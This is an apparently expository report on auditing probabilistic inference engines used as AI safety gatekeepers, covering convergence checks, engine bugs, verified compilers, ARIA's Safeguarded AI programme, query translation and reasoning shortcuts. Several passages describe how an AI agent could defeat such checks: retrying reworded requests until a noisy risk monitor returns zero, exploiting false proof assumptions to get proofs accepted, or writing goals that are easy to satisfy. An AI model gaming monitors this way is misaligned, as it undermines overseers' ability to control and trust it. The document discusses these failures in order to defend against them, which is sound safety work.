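A statistician with one model can look at plots and investigate every warning, but an automated system needs fixed rules. Suppose it answers a million queries, inference fails on 1% of them, and the checks catch 90% of the failures while wrongly flagging 1% of good answers. The system would withhold 9,000 bad answers and 9,900 good ones, and release the other 1,000 bad ones. Those 1,000 failures would probably be similar, because related queries tend to have the same hidden regions.

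Checking every variable in a large model creates too many false alarms. If each of 1,000 independent checks has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of runs that have converged will fail at least one. It's more practical to check the quantity in the query and one or two that depend on the whole model, such as the joint probability of the state and the evidence.

The builder can estimate how many accepted answers have not converged by rerunning a random sample of those queries for much longer and with a different sampler. If 1,000 reruns all agree with the original answers, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of accepted answers have failures that such a rerun would expose.

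Software that submits queries can also exploit random error, even unintentionally. Suppose an AI agent may act only if the estimated risk of harm is below 1 in 100,000, and the true risk of some action is 1 in 10,000. A run of 10,000 independent draws has a 37% chance of returning an estimate of zero. If the agent rewords its request and tries five times, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one zero. The monitor can prevent this by comparing the upper bound, instead of the estimate, with the limit. With 10,000 draws, the bound is never below 3 in 10,000, so the agent can't get approval by trying again.

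## Auditing the engine's code and the translation of the question

A sampler that has fully converged can still give a wrong answer if its code has a bug, or if the query it received doesn't match the question somebody asked. People can read both the code and the query, which is why supporters call such systems auditable. The word can mean at least four things:

| What an auditor can do | What this establishes | What can still be wrong |
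|---|---|---|
| Read the algorithm | The intended steps make sense | The code may not follow them |
| Prove that the code implements it | Every run follows those steps | The world model and the query |
| Replay one answer | How the engine arrived at this number | A faulty calculation repeats exactly |
| Understand the model | What the learned parts mean and how they combine | The parts may not be true |

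Reading the algorithm is often easy. In *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, Tassarotti and Tristan (2023) print a simplified Metropolis-Hastings loop in 12 lines of C. The model it runs on can be much larger. Reading 80,000 learned probabilities at ten seconds each would take about 220 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work.

Even a model made of short, readable parts can be hard to understand as a whole. PoE-World, for example, multiplies the predictions of many small programs. A similar system might have 5,000 programs, 20 of which give a 0.55 probability that some action is safe, while the rest don't affect the prediction. Each of the 20 predictions is almost neutral, but if each has an exponent of 1, the combined probability is 0.98. If all 20 programs rely on the same clue, the system has counted one piece of weak evidence 20 times.

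This is hard to detect by replaying the answer. An auditor who has the stored query, model, data, software version and random seed can repeat the calculation with one program removed at a time. Removing any one of the 20 lowers the answer only from 0.982 to 0.978, so no single program seems to matter. The auditor would have to suspect that the 20 are related and remove them together. LawZero's design has a similar gap, because the readable code that decides whether to release an answer compares two numbers from a trained network.

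### Bugs in real inference engines

Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, studied past bug fixes in Stan, Edward and Pyro and found 118 that concerned probabilistic inference. They then built ProbFuzz, which generates small probabilistic programs with matching data, runs them on several engines, and flags crashes, invalid numbers and differing results. They found 67 new bugs with it.

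| Kind of bug | Past fixes | New bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the wrong size or outside the allowed range | 38 | 54 |
| Inaccurate answers from a wrong algorithm or formula | 35 | 5 |
| Misuse of the underlying programming language | 26 | 5 |
| General numerical errors | 19 | 3 |

By publication, developers had accepted 51 of the new reports and rejected eight. The software is now old, but the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing. The inaccurate answers are the most worrying because they look plausible. Some past bugs counted values twice, left terms out of formulas or normalised data that was already normalised. Another made repeated runs of the same program give widely different results, which would also make an answer hard to replay.

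In one of the new cases, every y in the data was exactly seven times the matching x, so the estimated slope should have been 7. Edward, Pyro and BUGS all gave about 7, while Stan gave about 1. The program described the noise with a distribution that covers only values between 0 and 1, but it omitted the separate declaration of those limits that Stan expects. Stan's sampler tried values outside the range, printed warnings and carried on. Declaring the limits corrected the estimate. It is debatable whether this is a bug in Stan or in the program, but a language model that writes Stan programs could easily leave out the limits too, and an automated system that ignores warnings would release the wrong estimate.

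Comparing engines works only if their faults differ. Of the accepted fixes, 30 were in PyTorch, the library that Pyro runs on, so two engines built on PyTorch could share a fault and agree on a wrong answer. Small errors are also hard to separate from sampling noise. Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 had a bug that slightly biased the results of almost every program, and nobody noticed for more than six months. A tester would need about two million independent draws for a bias of 0.001 in a probability near 0.69 to be three times the standard error.

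Later work has made testing more systematic. *Storm* (Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) automatically shrank 47 programs that had made Stan or Pyro fail, to help developers find the cause. The shortened Stan programs had 49% less code and needed 96% fewer iterations. A test of code that uses randomness can pass by luck, so testers usually repeat it an arbitrary number of times, whereas *ProbTest* (2025) gives a statistical guarantee.

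Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, used that method to choose 200 repetitions for each of their own tests. An outcome with a 3% chance per run has only about a 0.2% chance of never appearing in 200 runs. They tested models rather than engines, and turned advice from a statistics textbook into 17 automatic checks for PyMC programs. One check simulates data from known values and tests whether the program recovers them. Only six of their 123 tests gave inconsistent results, all on complicated models.

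Jarma and colleagues also tried *mutation testing*, which deliberately inserts bugs to check whether the tests catch them. A standard tool made 3,797 altered models by, for example, replacing multiplication with subtraction. Most crashed before any check could run, and the alterations that passed the tests had no significant effect on the models' distributions. Changing a number in the code produced by far the most useful failures. Teams checking whether their tests catch statistical mistakes should therefore plant wrong probabilities, such as 0.05 in place of 0.01, as well as ordinary coding errors.

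### Proofs about the code

Testing covers only the programs that somebody runs, while a proof can cover every program in a language. Tassarotti and Tristan built ProbCompCert, which translates a subset of Stan into C and then uses an existing verified compiler to produce machine code. They used the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof by computer, to verify three stages of the translation:

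1. Replace each statement that a variable follows some distribution with code that adds the matching term to the log score.
2. Replace unknowns that have limits with unknowns that can take any value, which are easier for a sampler to handle.
3. Remove constants that don't affect the posterior.

A small mistake in the second stage can go unnoticed. For a coin with unknown bias p, the compiler introduces an unrestricted number u and sets p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Equal steps in u produce unequal steps in p, so the compiler must multiply the density by p(1 − p), a correction called the *Jacobian*. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the average bias after three heads and one tail should be 0.667, but a compiler that forgot the Jacobian would give 0.75. After 300 heads and 100 tails, the correct average would be 0.749 and the faulty one 0.750. In both cases, the faulty compiler's chains would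 agree with each other because they would all have converged to the same wrong distribution.

Work on the third stage uncovered an error in Stan's manual, which stated that Stan's shortcut of dropping constants never changes the sampling. The shortcut can change it when a program chooses between branches based on the value of an unknown. Suppose one branch observes a single value from a standard normal distribution and the other observes two. Stan drops a factor of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, for each observation, so the second branch gets 2.5 times too much weight relative to the first. If each branch should have a probability of 0.5, the second gets 0.71. Stan's developers confirmed that such counterexamples exist. ProbCompCert checks for such cases and keeps the constants when they matter.

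The three stages contain 530 lines of code. Their proofs, together with the formal definition of the language and a library of mathematics, take about 9,800 lines, more than 18 for each line of code. On four of five small benchmarks, the sampler took less than 85% as long with ProbCompCert's verified code as with Stan's own density code.

Other researchers have verified different parts of probabilistic programming systems. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) describes an earlier compiler for a small functional language, with a machine-checked proof. *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018) gives a mathematical definition of core Stan and a translation into it that provably preserves a program's meaning. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee presented formally verified samplers for programs with loops and conditioning at PLDI, a programming-languages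 conference, in 2023.

*Type systems*, which reject certain faulty programs before they run, can also rule out some unsound inference. Tassarotti and Tristan mention one by Lew and others that lets programmers combine inference methods while guaranteeing correctness. Karwowski and colleagues, whose SafeStan restricts how a program can score itself, cite another from 2021 that enforces *absolute continuity*. For a learned proposal, this means that the network must give nonzero probability to every state that is possible under the model. Such a type system would reject a network that can never propose "sprinkler only", but accept one that proposes it once in a million steps and gets stuck in practice.

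### What the proofs leave out

ProbCompCert's proofs don't cover the parser, the sampling loop or the code that proposes moves. A bug in Stan 2.10 to 2.13 was reported under the title "NUTS Sampler Broken". Tassarotti and Tristan say their approach would catch such bugs, but somebody would first have to extend the proofs to the sampler. ProbCompCert also uses a much simpler sampler than Stan's and lacks features such as nested arrays.

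The ProbCompCert proofs also don't account for rounding. They treat numbers as exact, but computers store most of them to about 16 digits. Multiplying 400 probabilities of 0.1 should give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, but this is too small for standard floating-point arithmetic, which returns zero. If every explanation of the data gets a probability of zero, the engine has to divide zero by zero. Engines avoid this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, but a proof that assumes exact numbers would hold for either version.

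A proof about the engine can't establish that a neural network's outputs are right. In DeepProbLog's digit example, a proof could show that the engine correctly combines the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, but the network may have misread the image. Separate tools can prove that a network meets a formally stated property, but they can't prove that it reads every 3 correctly, because nobody has a formal definition of what makes an image a 3.

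### AI-written proofs and the Safeguarded AI programme

Verifying a full engine by hand would be expensive, because each line of code needs more than 18 lines of proof. AI agents could reduce the cost, and partly for this reason the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas, such as running an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. An AI system's proposals would have to pass a "gatekeeper", which would check them against a formal model of the world and a specification of acceptable risk. The specification could, for instance, limit how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

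The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would arrive without its help, and thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams applying for the next phase of machine learning work. ARIA cancelled that phase and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus.

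Ammann, who has replaced davidad as the programme's director, writes in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that verification "has not kept pace". The programme now aims to have fleets of agents produce formally verified software at scale. Ammann also considers international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

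The new plan could make it much easier to prove things about an explicit engine's code, but it helps less with proving that a world model is true. Ammann suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain, verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check would not catch an error such as 0.05 in place of 0.01 in the lawn model, because the model would still be consistent.

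Starting assumptions also matter more when agents write the proofs. In the ARIA interview, davidad argued that a small, trusted proof checker would be much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. ProbCompCert's assumptions about exact numbers imply that the order of addition never matters, but in standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 depending on the order. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so these assumptions could in principle support a "proof" that a broken compiler is correct.

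Tassarotti and Tristan keep the false assumptions in a separate module and think it unlikely that anyone would exploit them by accident. That is reasonable for human authors, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find the contradiction the way a language model found likelihood hacking. An auditor should therefore check which assumptions each finished proof relies on and what exactly it proves. Ammann similarly argues that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

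### Turning a question into a query

The query is also a specification, and a learned translator usually writes it, as in the Model Synthesis Architecture. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a broader version for AI agents in unfamiliar situations. A language model would write a formal goal and a program that models the situation. A verifier would check one against the other and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise what it wrote.

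This loop can catch a program that doesn't meet its stated goal, but the goal may be wrong. In Delgrange's example, a robot has to deliver a package while always avoiding collisions. If the language model writes "avoid collisions until the package arrives", the verifier will accept a plan in which the robot hits someone on its way back. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's results to train the language model. Without a separate check on the goal, this training could reward the language model for writing goals that are easy to satisfy.

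Translation errors can change an answer enormously. Suppose someone asks whether a pump will fail, meaning within the next ten years, but the translator writes a query covering only the next day. If the pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, the engine correctly returns 0.01%, while the answer to the intended question is about 31%.

Some failures are obvious because the code doesn't run, as with most of the programs for Domke's gold problem. Code that runs but is wrong is more dangerous, and Xu and colleagues found errors of this kind at rates of 15% to 47%. Those rates include poor modelling choices as well as misread descriptions, and translating a short question into a query on an existing model should be easier than writing a whole program. Even so, the rates give a builder good reason to measure the translator's own error rate before relying on the engine.

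The rate of translation errors can be measured even for questions whose answers can't be checked. A reviewer can tell whether a query refers to the right drug, the right kind of harm and the right period without knowing whether the drug will cause harm in twenty years. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen translations and find no mistakes, the builder can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions is below about 1%.

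### Checking a translation

*Back-translation* turns the formal query into ordinary language so that the user can compare it with the original question. It is easy to do, but it can hide errors in the translation. If the pump query refers to a variable called "failure", the back-translation may read "How likely is it that the pump fails?", which matches the question even if the variable's definition differs from what the user meant. The software should write out the definition instead of the name, as in "How likely is it that the pump stops working within the next 24 hours?"

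The system can also request several translations and compare them. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, all three of three translations will be wrong for about 1 in 1,000 questions. But some questions are ambiguous in a way that misleads every translator. If half of the errors come from such questions, all three will be wrong about 5% of the time. Using different language models and rewording the question may help, but agreement can't rule out a shared misunderstanding.

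Disagreement between two queries is more informative, because the engine can use the explicit world model to find a situation in which one query counts the event as having happened and the other doesn't, such as the pump failing in its third year. The user then only has to say whether that situation counts. Ammann similarly wants auditing tools to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The comparison should cover the evidence as well as the question, since a translator can also wrongly record a neighbour's report of rain as a fact.

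Human review is the most direct check, but it is slow. At one minute per query, a million queries would take almost 17,000 hours. A builder can reserve individual review for the most important questions and have experts approve a set of query templates for the rest. Each template should clearly define terms such as "failure" and leave blanks for details such as the time period. The translator then chooses a template and fills in the blanks, which is easier to test than free translation. The system should refuse any question that fits none of the templates.

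## Testing whether accuracy carries over to questions that cannot be checked

If the query is right, the code has no bugs and the sampler has converged, the system returns the answer its world model implies. That answer may be much less accurate on questions that cannot be checked than on those that can. A builder can measure the difference by including questions whose answers the tester knows but withholds until the end, so that the system cannot check them.

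### The withheld-variable test

Imagine a company that has taken apart 5,000 failed pumps and recorded which part had worn out. It also has each pump's temperature, vibration and running hours. A test could go like this:

1. The tester picks a variable to withhold, here the worn part, and removes it from everything the builders and the system can see, including repair notes that mention it.
2. The builders train and tune the system on observable questions, such as how hot a pump will be tomorrow.
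3. The tester freezes the system and asks it about the withheld variable.
4. The tester scores both sets of answers in the same way. Of the statements about worn parts that get a probability near 0.7, for example, about 70% should be true.

Testing a single setting takes few revealed values. The two lawn models described earlier, which no record of wet and dry grass could separate, give P(rain | wet) as 0.694 and 0.564. Checking for rain on about 110 wet mornings would separate them by three standard errors. But a thousand questions about one lawn all depend on the same few numbers, so they count as roughly one test, and a general claim needs many separate settings. If none of 60 settings shows a large gap in accuracy between observable and hidden questions, the tester can be 95% confident that such gaps occur in fewer than about 5% of similar settings.

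Running several versions of the system helps to locate the cause of a gap:

| Version | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| True model with an exact engine (simulated settings only) | The best score any system could get |
| Learned model with a fixed engine | Model error, as the shortfall from the best score |
| Same learned model with a trained inference network | The inference error that the network adds |
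| Network trained to go straight from questions to answers | Whether a separate world model helps at all |

A large gap is clear evidence that accuracy doesn't carry over, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it does, because the tester can only withhold variables that somebody has measured. Those may be easier to infer than variables nobody can check. For example, it is probably easier to infer a worn bearing from a pump's temperature than to infer a drug's effects in twenty years from today's trials.

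In a simulation, the tester can withhold any information, but a simulator built on the same assumptions as the world model will make the model look more accurate than it is. Simulation-based calibration is the extreme case, since the world model itself generates the test data. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that using a world model to evaluate another system is of little use unless the world model is sufficiently independent of that system and its simulations cover the conditions the system will face.

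Once the builders have seen the scores on the hidden variables and changed the system in response, those variables are no longer hidden, and the next round needs new ones.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Digit addition, the standard example for DeepProbLog, is already a withheld-variable test, because the system trains only on the sums but the tester knows which digit each image shows. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term *reasoning shortcut* for a way of getting the right labels from the wrong concepts, and proved that DeepProbLog can learn such shortcuts.

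Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a training set of just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose the network reads every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2:

| Question | What the engine computes | Engine's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 (training) | 4 + 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 + 2 (training) | 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 |
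| 2 + 5 (new pair) | 3 + 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 − 2 (new task) | 2 − 3 | −1 | 1 |

The engine's arithmetic is correct on every line. Both training sums are right, so training gives no signal to correct the swap. Adding two training sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would rule it out. The first forces the network to read a 5 correctly, which determines how it must read the 4 and the 3. Then 3 + 2 = 5 determines how it must read the 2.

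More training data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog on every possible pair of digits, using one network that looked at both images together. Of 30 runs that fitted the data almost perfectly, 29 learned a shortcut. Such a network can report the two digits in reverse order, which never changes their sum. When the network had to read each image separately, none of 30 runs learned a shortcut.

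Reading the images separately did not ensure correct digit recognition when the training data were incomplete. In a second experiment, the training data included only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The researchers measured performance by F1, which reaches 100% only when a system recognises every class perfectly. DeepProbLog scored 85% on the sums but 0.1% on the digits. Two other systems that combine neural networks with logic scored above 98% on the sums but below 0.5% on the digits.

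*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested DeepProbLog, trained on some sums of the digits 0 to 4, on the remaining sums of the same digits. The same exact-inference engine computed the answers to both familiar and new sums. DeepProbLog was right on at least 90% of the familiar sums and almost none of the new ones. Its *calibration error*, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 2% on familiar sums and 92% on new ones.

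The problem also appears in more realistic tasks, such as deciding from dashcam images which driving actions are safe. In this task, the system infers the actions from 21 concepts, such as a clear road or a red light. In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog scored 71% on the actions but only 39% on the concepts. If the rule is "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", a network can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. If that network were reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians wouldn't prevent this, because the proof would apply only to what the network labels as a pedestrian.

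A shortcut is acceptable if the system will only answer the kinds of question it was trained on, since Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview that shortcuts leave those answers just as accurate. But the argument for trusting answers that cannot be checked depends on accuracy carrying over to other kinds of question, and with a shortcut it does not.

### Checking the rules before training

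Whether a shortcut is possible depends partly on the rule. Take two yes-or-no concepts, each written as 0 or 1. If the label is twice the first plus the second, the four combinations give the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label comes from only one combination. If the label is 1 whenever at least one concept is 1, three combinations give the same label, and the network can mistake one for another and still predict the label correctly. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) showed that, in general, labels alone aren't enough to identify the correct concepts.

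A builder can look for this ambiguity before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat it as a logic puzzle about whether the constraints allow only one way to match concepts to their meanings. A quick check is to swap two values, as with the 2 and the 3, and see whether the constraints still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. If no swap works, there may still be a shortcut that rearranges three or more values at once.

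A complete check for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so it can be very slow. If the check finds shortcuts, an algorithm can add constraints until only the intended meanings remain, but someone has to be able to supply constraints that are true. For addition, for example, any useful new rule would turn it into a different task.

### Concept labels and disagreeing networks

The most direct remedy is to reveal some of the withheld concepts during training. The table shows concept F1 scores, all obtained with DeepProbLog. The prototype results come from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) and the others from the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues.

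| Remedy | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for two of the ten digits | Even and odd pairs | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same labels and two training penalties | Even and odd pairs | 0.1% | 96% |
| Training on sums and products together, instead of sums alone | Three pairs of digits | 0% | 99.8% |
| One labelled image per digit, as a prototype | Even and odd pairs | 4% | 96% |
| Concept labels | Driving | 39% | 61% |
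| 126 labelled images, as prototypes | Driving | 8% | 16% |

One of the two penalties discourages concepts from which the system can't reconstruct the image, and the other discourages using some digits much more than others. Neither worked alone, and a different system reached only 47% with the same combination of labels and penalties.

A *prototype* is the average of the network's internal representations of a concept's labelled examples. The network classifies each image by its distance from the prototypes, so a single labelled image continues to influence training. An ordinary network scored 55% when the same images, along with more than 150 altered copies, were used only to pretrain it.

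None of these remedies works nearly as well on driving scenes. Concept labels raised the concept score but lowered the action score from 71% to 68%. The two driving experiments started from very different scores, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

Besides labels, the way a system connects its rules to the network strongly affects whether it learns shortcuts, as Takemura and Inoue (2026) found in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*.

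If concept labels are unavailable, a builder can still try to find out which concepts are unreliable. The BEARS method trains several networks in turn, rewarding each for getting the task labels right and for disagreeing with the earlier networks about the concepts. Suppose one network calls both pedestrians and red lights "red light" and another calls both "pedestrian". Their averaged predictions are split between those two concepts but confident about green lights, which both networks recognise.

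On the sums of digits 0 to 4, BEARS cut DeepProbLog's calibration error from 69% to 37% for digits and from 92% to 39% for new sums. Another ensemble method, which also pushes its networks to differ but doesn't take the rules into account, reduced the errors only to 64% and 83%. With BEARS, however, the error on familiar sums rose from 2% to 9%. BEARS makes the system less confident about wrong concepts but doesn't correct them. It also helps to choose which objects to label. In a task with coloured shapes, labelling 50 objects that the networks disagreed about raised concept accuracy above 90%, while choosing objects at random left it around 75%.

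The engine has to handle this disagreement correctly. In the driving example, each network on its own gives a stopping probability of 1. If the engine keeps only the averages, 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.5 for a red light, and treats them as independent, the probability of stopping falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Marconato and colleagues note that many systems assume independence to speed up inference.

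### Accurate inference on corrupted images

In digit addition the network's readings were wrong. A system can also fail when the data don't determine some of its learned parameters. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied this in Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over a posterior distribution of the weights. The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which was about as close to exact inference as anyone could get for such models.

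On ordinary test images, one of these Bayesian averages was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network fitted in the usual way. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. A builder who chose between them by their accuracy on clean images would have picked the one that did much worse on pixelated images.

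The cause is easiest to see in pictures of handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black and have the value 0. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so a pixel that is always 0 gives no information about its weight. The posterior for the corner weights is therefore the same as their prior. The sampler correctly draws these weights at random, which does no harm as long as the corners stay black.

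Suppose noise gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5, and each of their weights has a standard deviation of 0.1. The input to a neuron then shifts at random by about √100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the shift, because this kind of neuron outputs 0 for every negative input. A neuron whose input should be 0 therefore outputs about 0.2 on average. Ordinary training avoids the problem by penalising large weights, which pushes any weight that doesn't help fit the training data to 0.

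Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant throughout the training data. Bayesian networks were fairly accurate on rotated or shifted digits, but with one choice of prior they were no more accurate than guessing on foggy images, while an average of ten ordinary networks was more than 90% accurate on them.

This is model error, since the engine was computing the posterior of a model with a poor prior for unfamiliar inputs. More accurate inference made the results worse, and several cruder approximations did better because they stay close to an ordinary fitted network. A readable world model can have the same problem. If the sprinkler never ran during the summer covered by the lawn diary, the engine's answer about the sprinkler's effect will come entirely from the prior.

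As a first remedy, Izmailov and colleagues used a prior that gave the weights little freedom in directions where the training images hardly vary. If this cut the standard deviation of the corner weights from 0.1 to 0.001, the random shift in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.005. The new prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with averages of ordinary networks in many tests, but on images with altered contrast they still did worse than a single network.

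Later, *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) showed that transforming the inputs can have the same effect as changing the prior. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) found that the prior helped averages of ordinary networks only slightly and reduced their accuracy a little on clean images. These averages never had the problem to the same degree. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a prior that adapts to each new input, so uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. It reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on both real and synthetic data.

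### Trained inference networks on unfamiliar data

The clearest case for a fixed engine comes from comparing it with a trained inference network on the same world model. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) did this in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, using a standard model of quick decisions. In this model, evidence builds up at some rate until it reaches one of two boundaries, and a fixed delay covers everything else, such as moving a finger. They simulated 500 data sets of 200 decisions each from known parameter values, then estimated those values with both a trained network and JAGS, an MCMC program.

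The network and JAGS were about equally accurate. The typical error was 0.113 for the network and 0.115 for JAGS on the rate of evidence, 0.076 and 0.081 on the distance between boundaries, and 0.014 for both on the delay. These figures leave out 29 data sets on which JAGS failed its convergence check, although the network produced estimates for those too.

However, the test data came from the same simulator as the network's training data. Suppose a quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of it has noise with variance 1. The exact posterior mean is half the measurement. More than 99% of simulated measurements fall between −4 and 4. If the real measurement is 12, the engine still returns 6, but training did not constrain the network's output, because the training data included almost no measurements that large.

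Wu and colleagues write that trained networks are more prone to such errors than MCMC when the model doesn't fit the data. They cite earlier work for this, and their own comparison used clean data. Li and colleagues tested a workflow that guards against these errors by sending unfamiliar data to importance weighting or MCMC.

A network can keep most of its accuracy on data unlike its training data. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) changed the test data for a network that fits regression models, for example by making the coefficients two or four times as variable as in training. Accuracy usually fell only a little, although one change to the prior caused a notable drop on every measure. A builder therefore has to test each kind of change separately, which isn't necessary for a sampler that has converged.

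Agreement with the world model can also be a disadvantage. The decision model requires the fixed delay to be no longer than the fastest response. If a participant's real delay is 0.3 seconds but one accidental key press comes after 0.1 seconds, an exact engine will estimate a delay of at most 0.1 seconds. The other 199 responses can't change that, because the model gives the accidental one a probability of zero under any longer delay.

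Wu and colleagues made their networks much more robust by adding extreme values to the training simulations, but this also made the networks less precise on clean data. Their change amounts to training the network on a different world model, in which some responses are accidents. An engineer using a fixed inference engine can make the same change by adding accidents to the world model directly, without retraining anything.

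### Which failures a fixed engine removes

A converged sampler or an exact engine removes the errors that a trained inference network makes because the data don't resemble the simulations it was trained on. It doesn't fix swapped digits, weights that the data never determined or accidental key presses, because in each case the world model's answer is wrong. Replacing a trained inference network with a fixed engine is worthwhile when the withheld-variable test shows a gap between the two. When the learned model with a fixed engine falls well short of the best possible score, more computation won't help.

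In that case the builder's money is better spent on labels. A sensible order is to check the rules for ambiguity, train several networks that disagree, and then label the concepts they disagree about most. The tester should keep some of those labels back, because accuracy on a concept the system has trained on does not show how accurate the system is on the others. If no one can label a concept, disagreement between the networks is a reason for the system to abstain. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a few networks may all have missed the correct interpretation.
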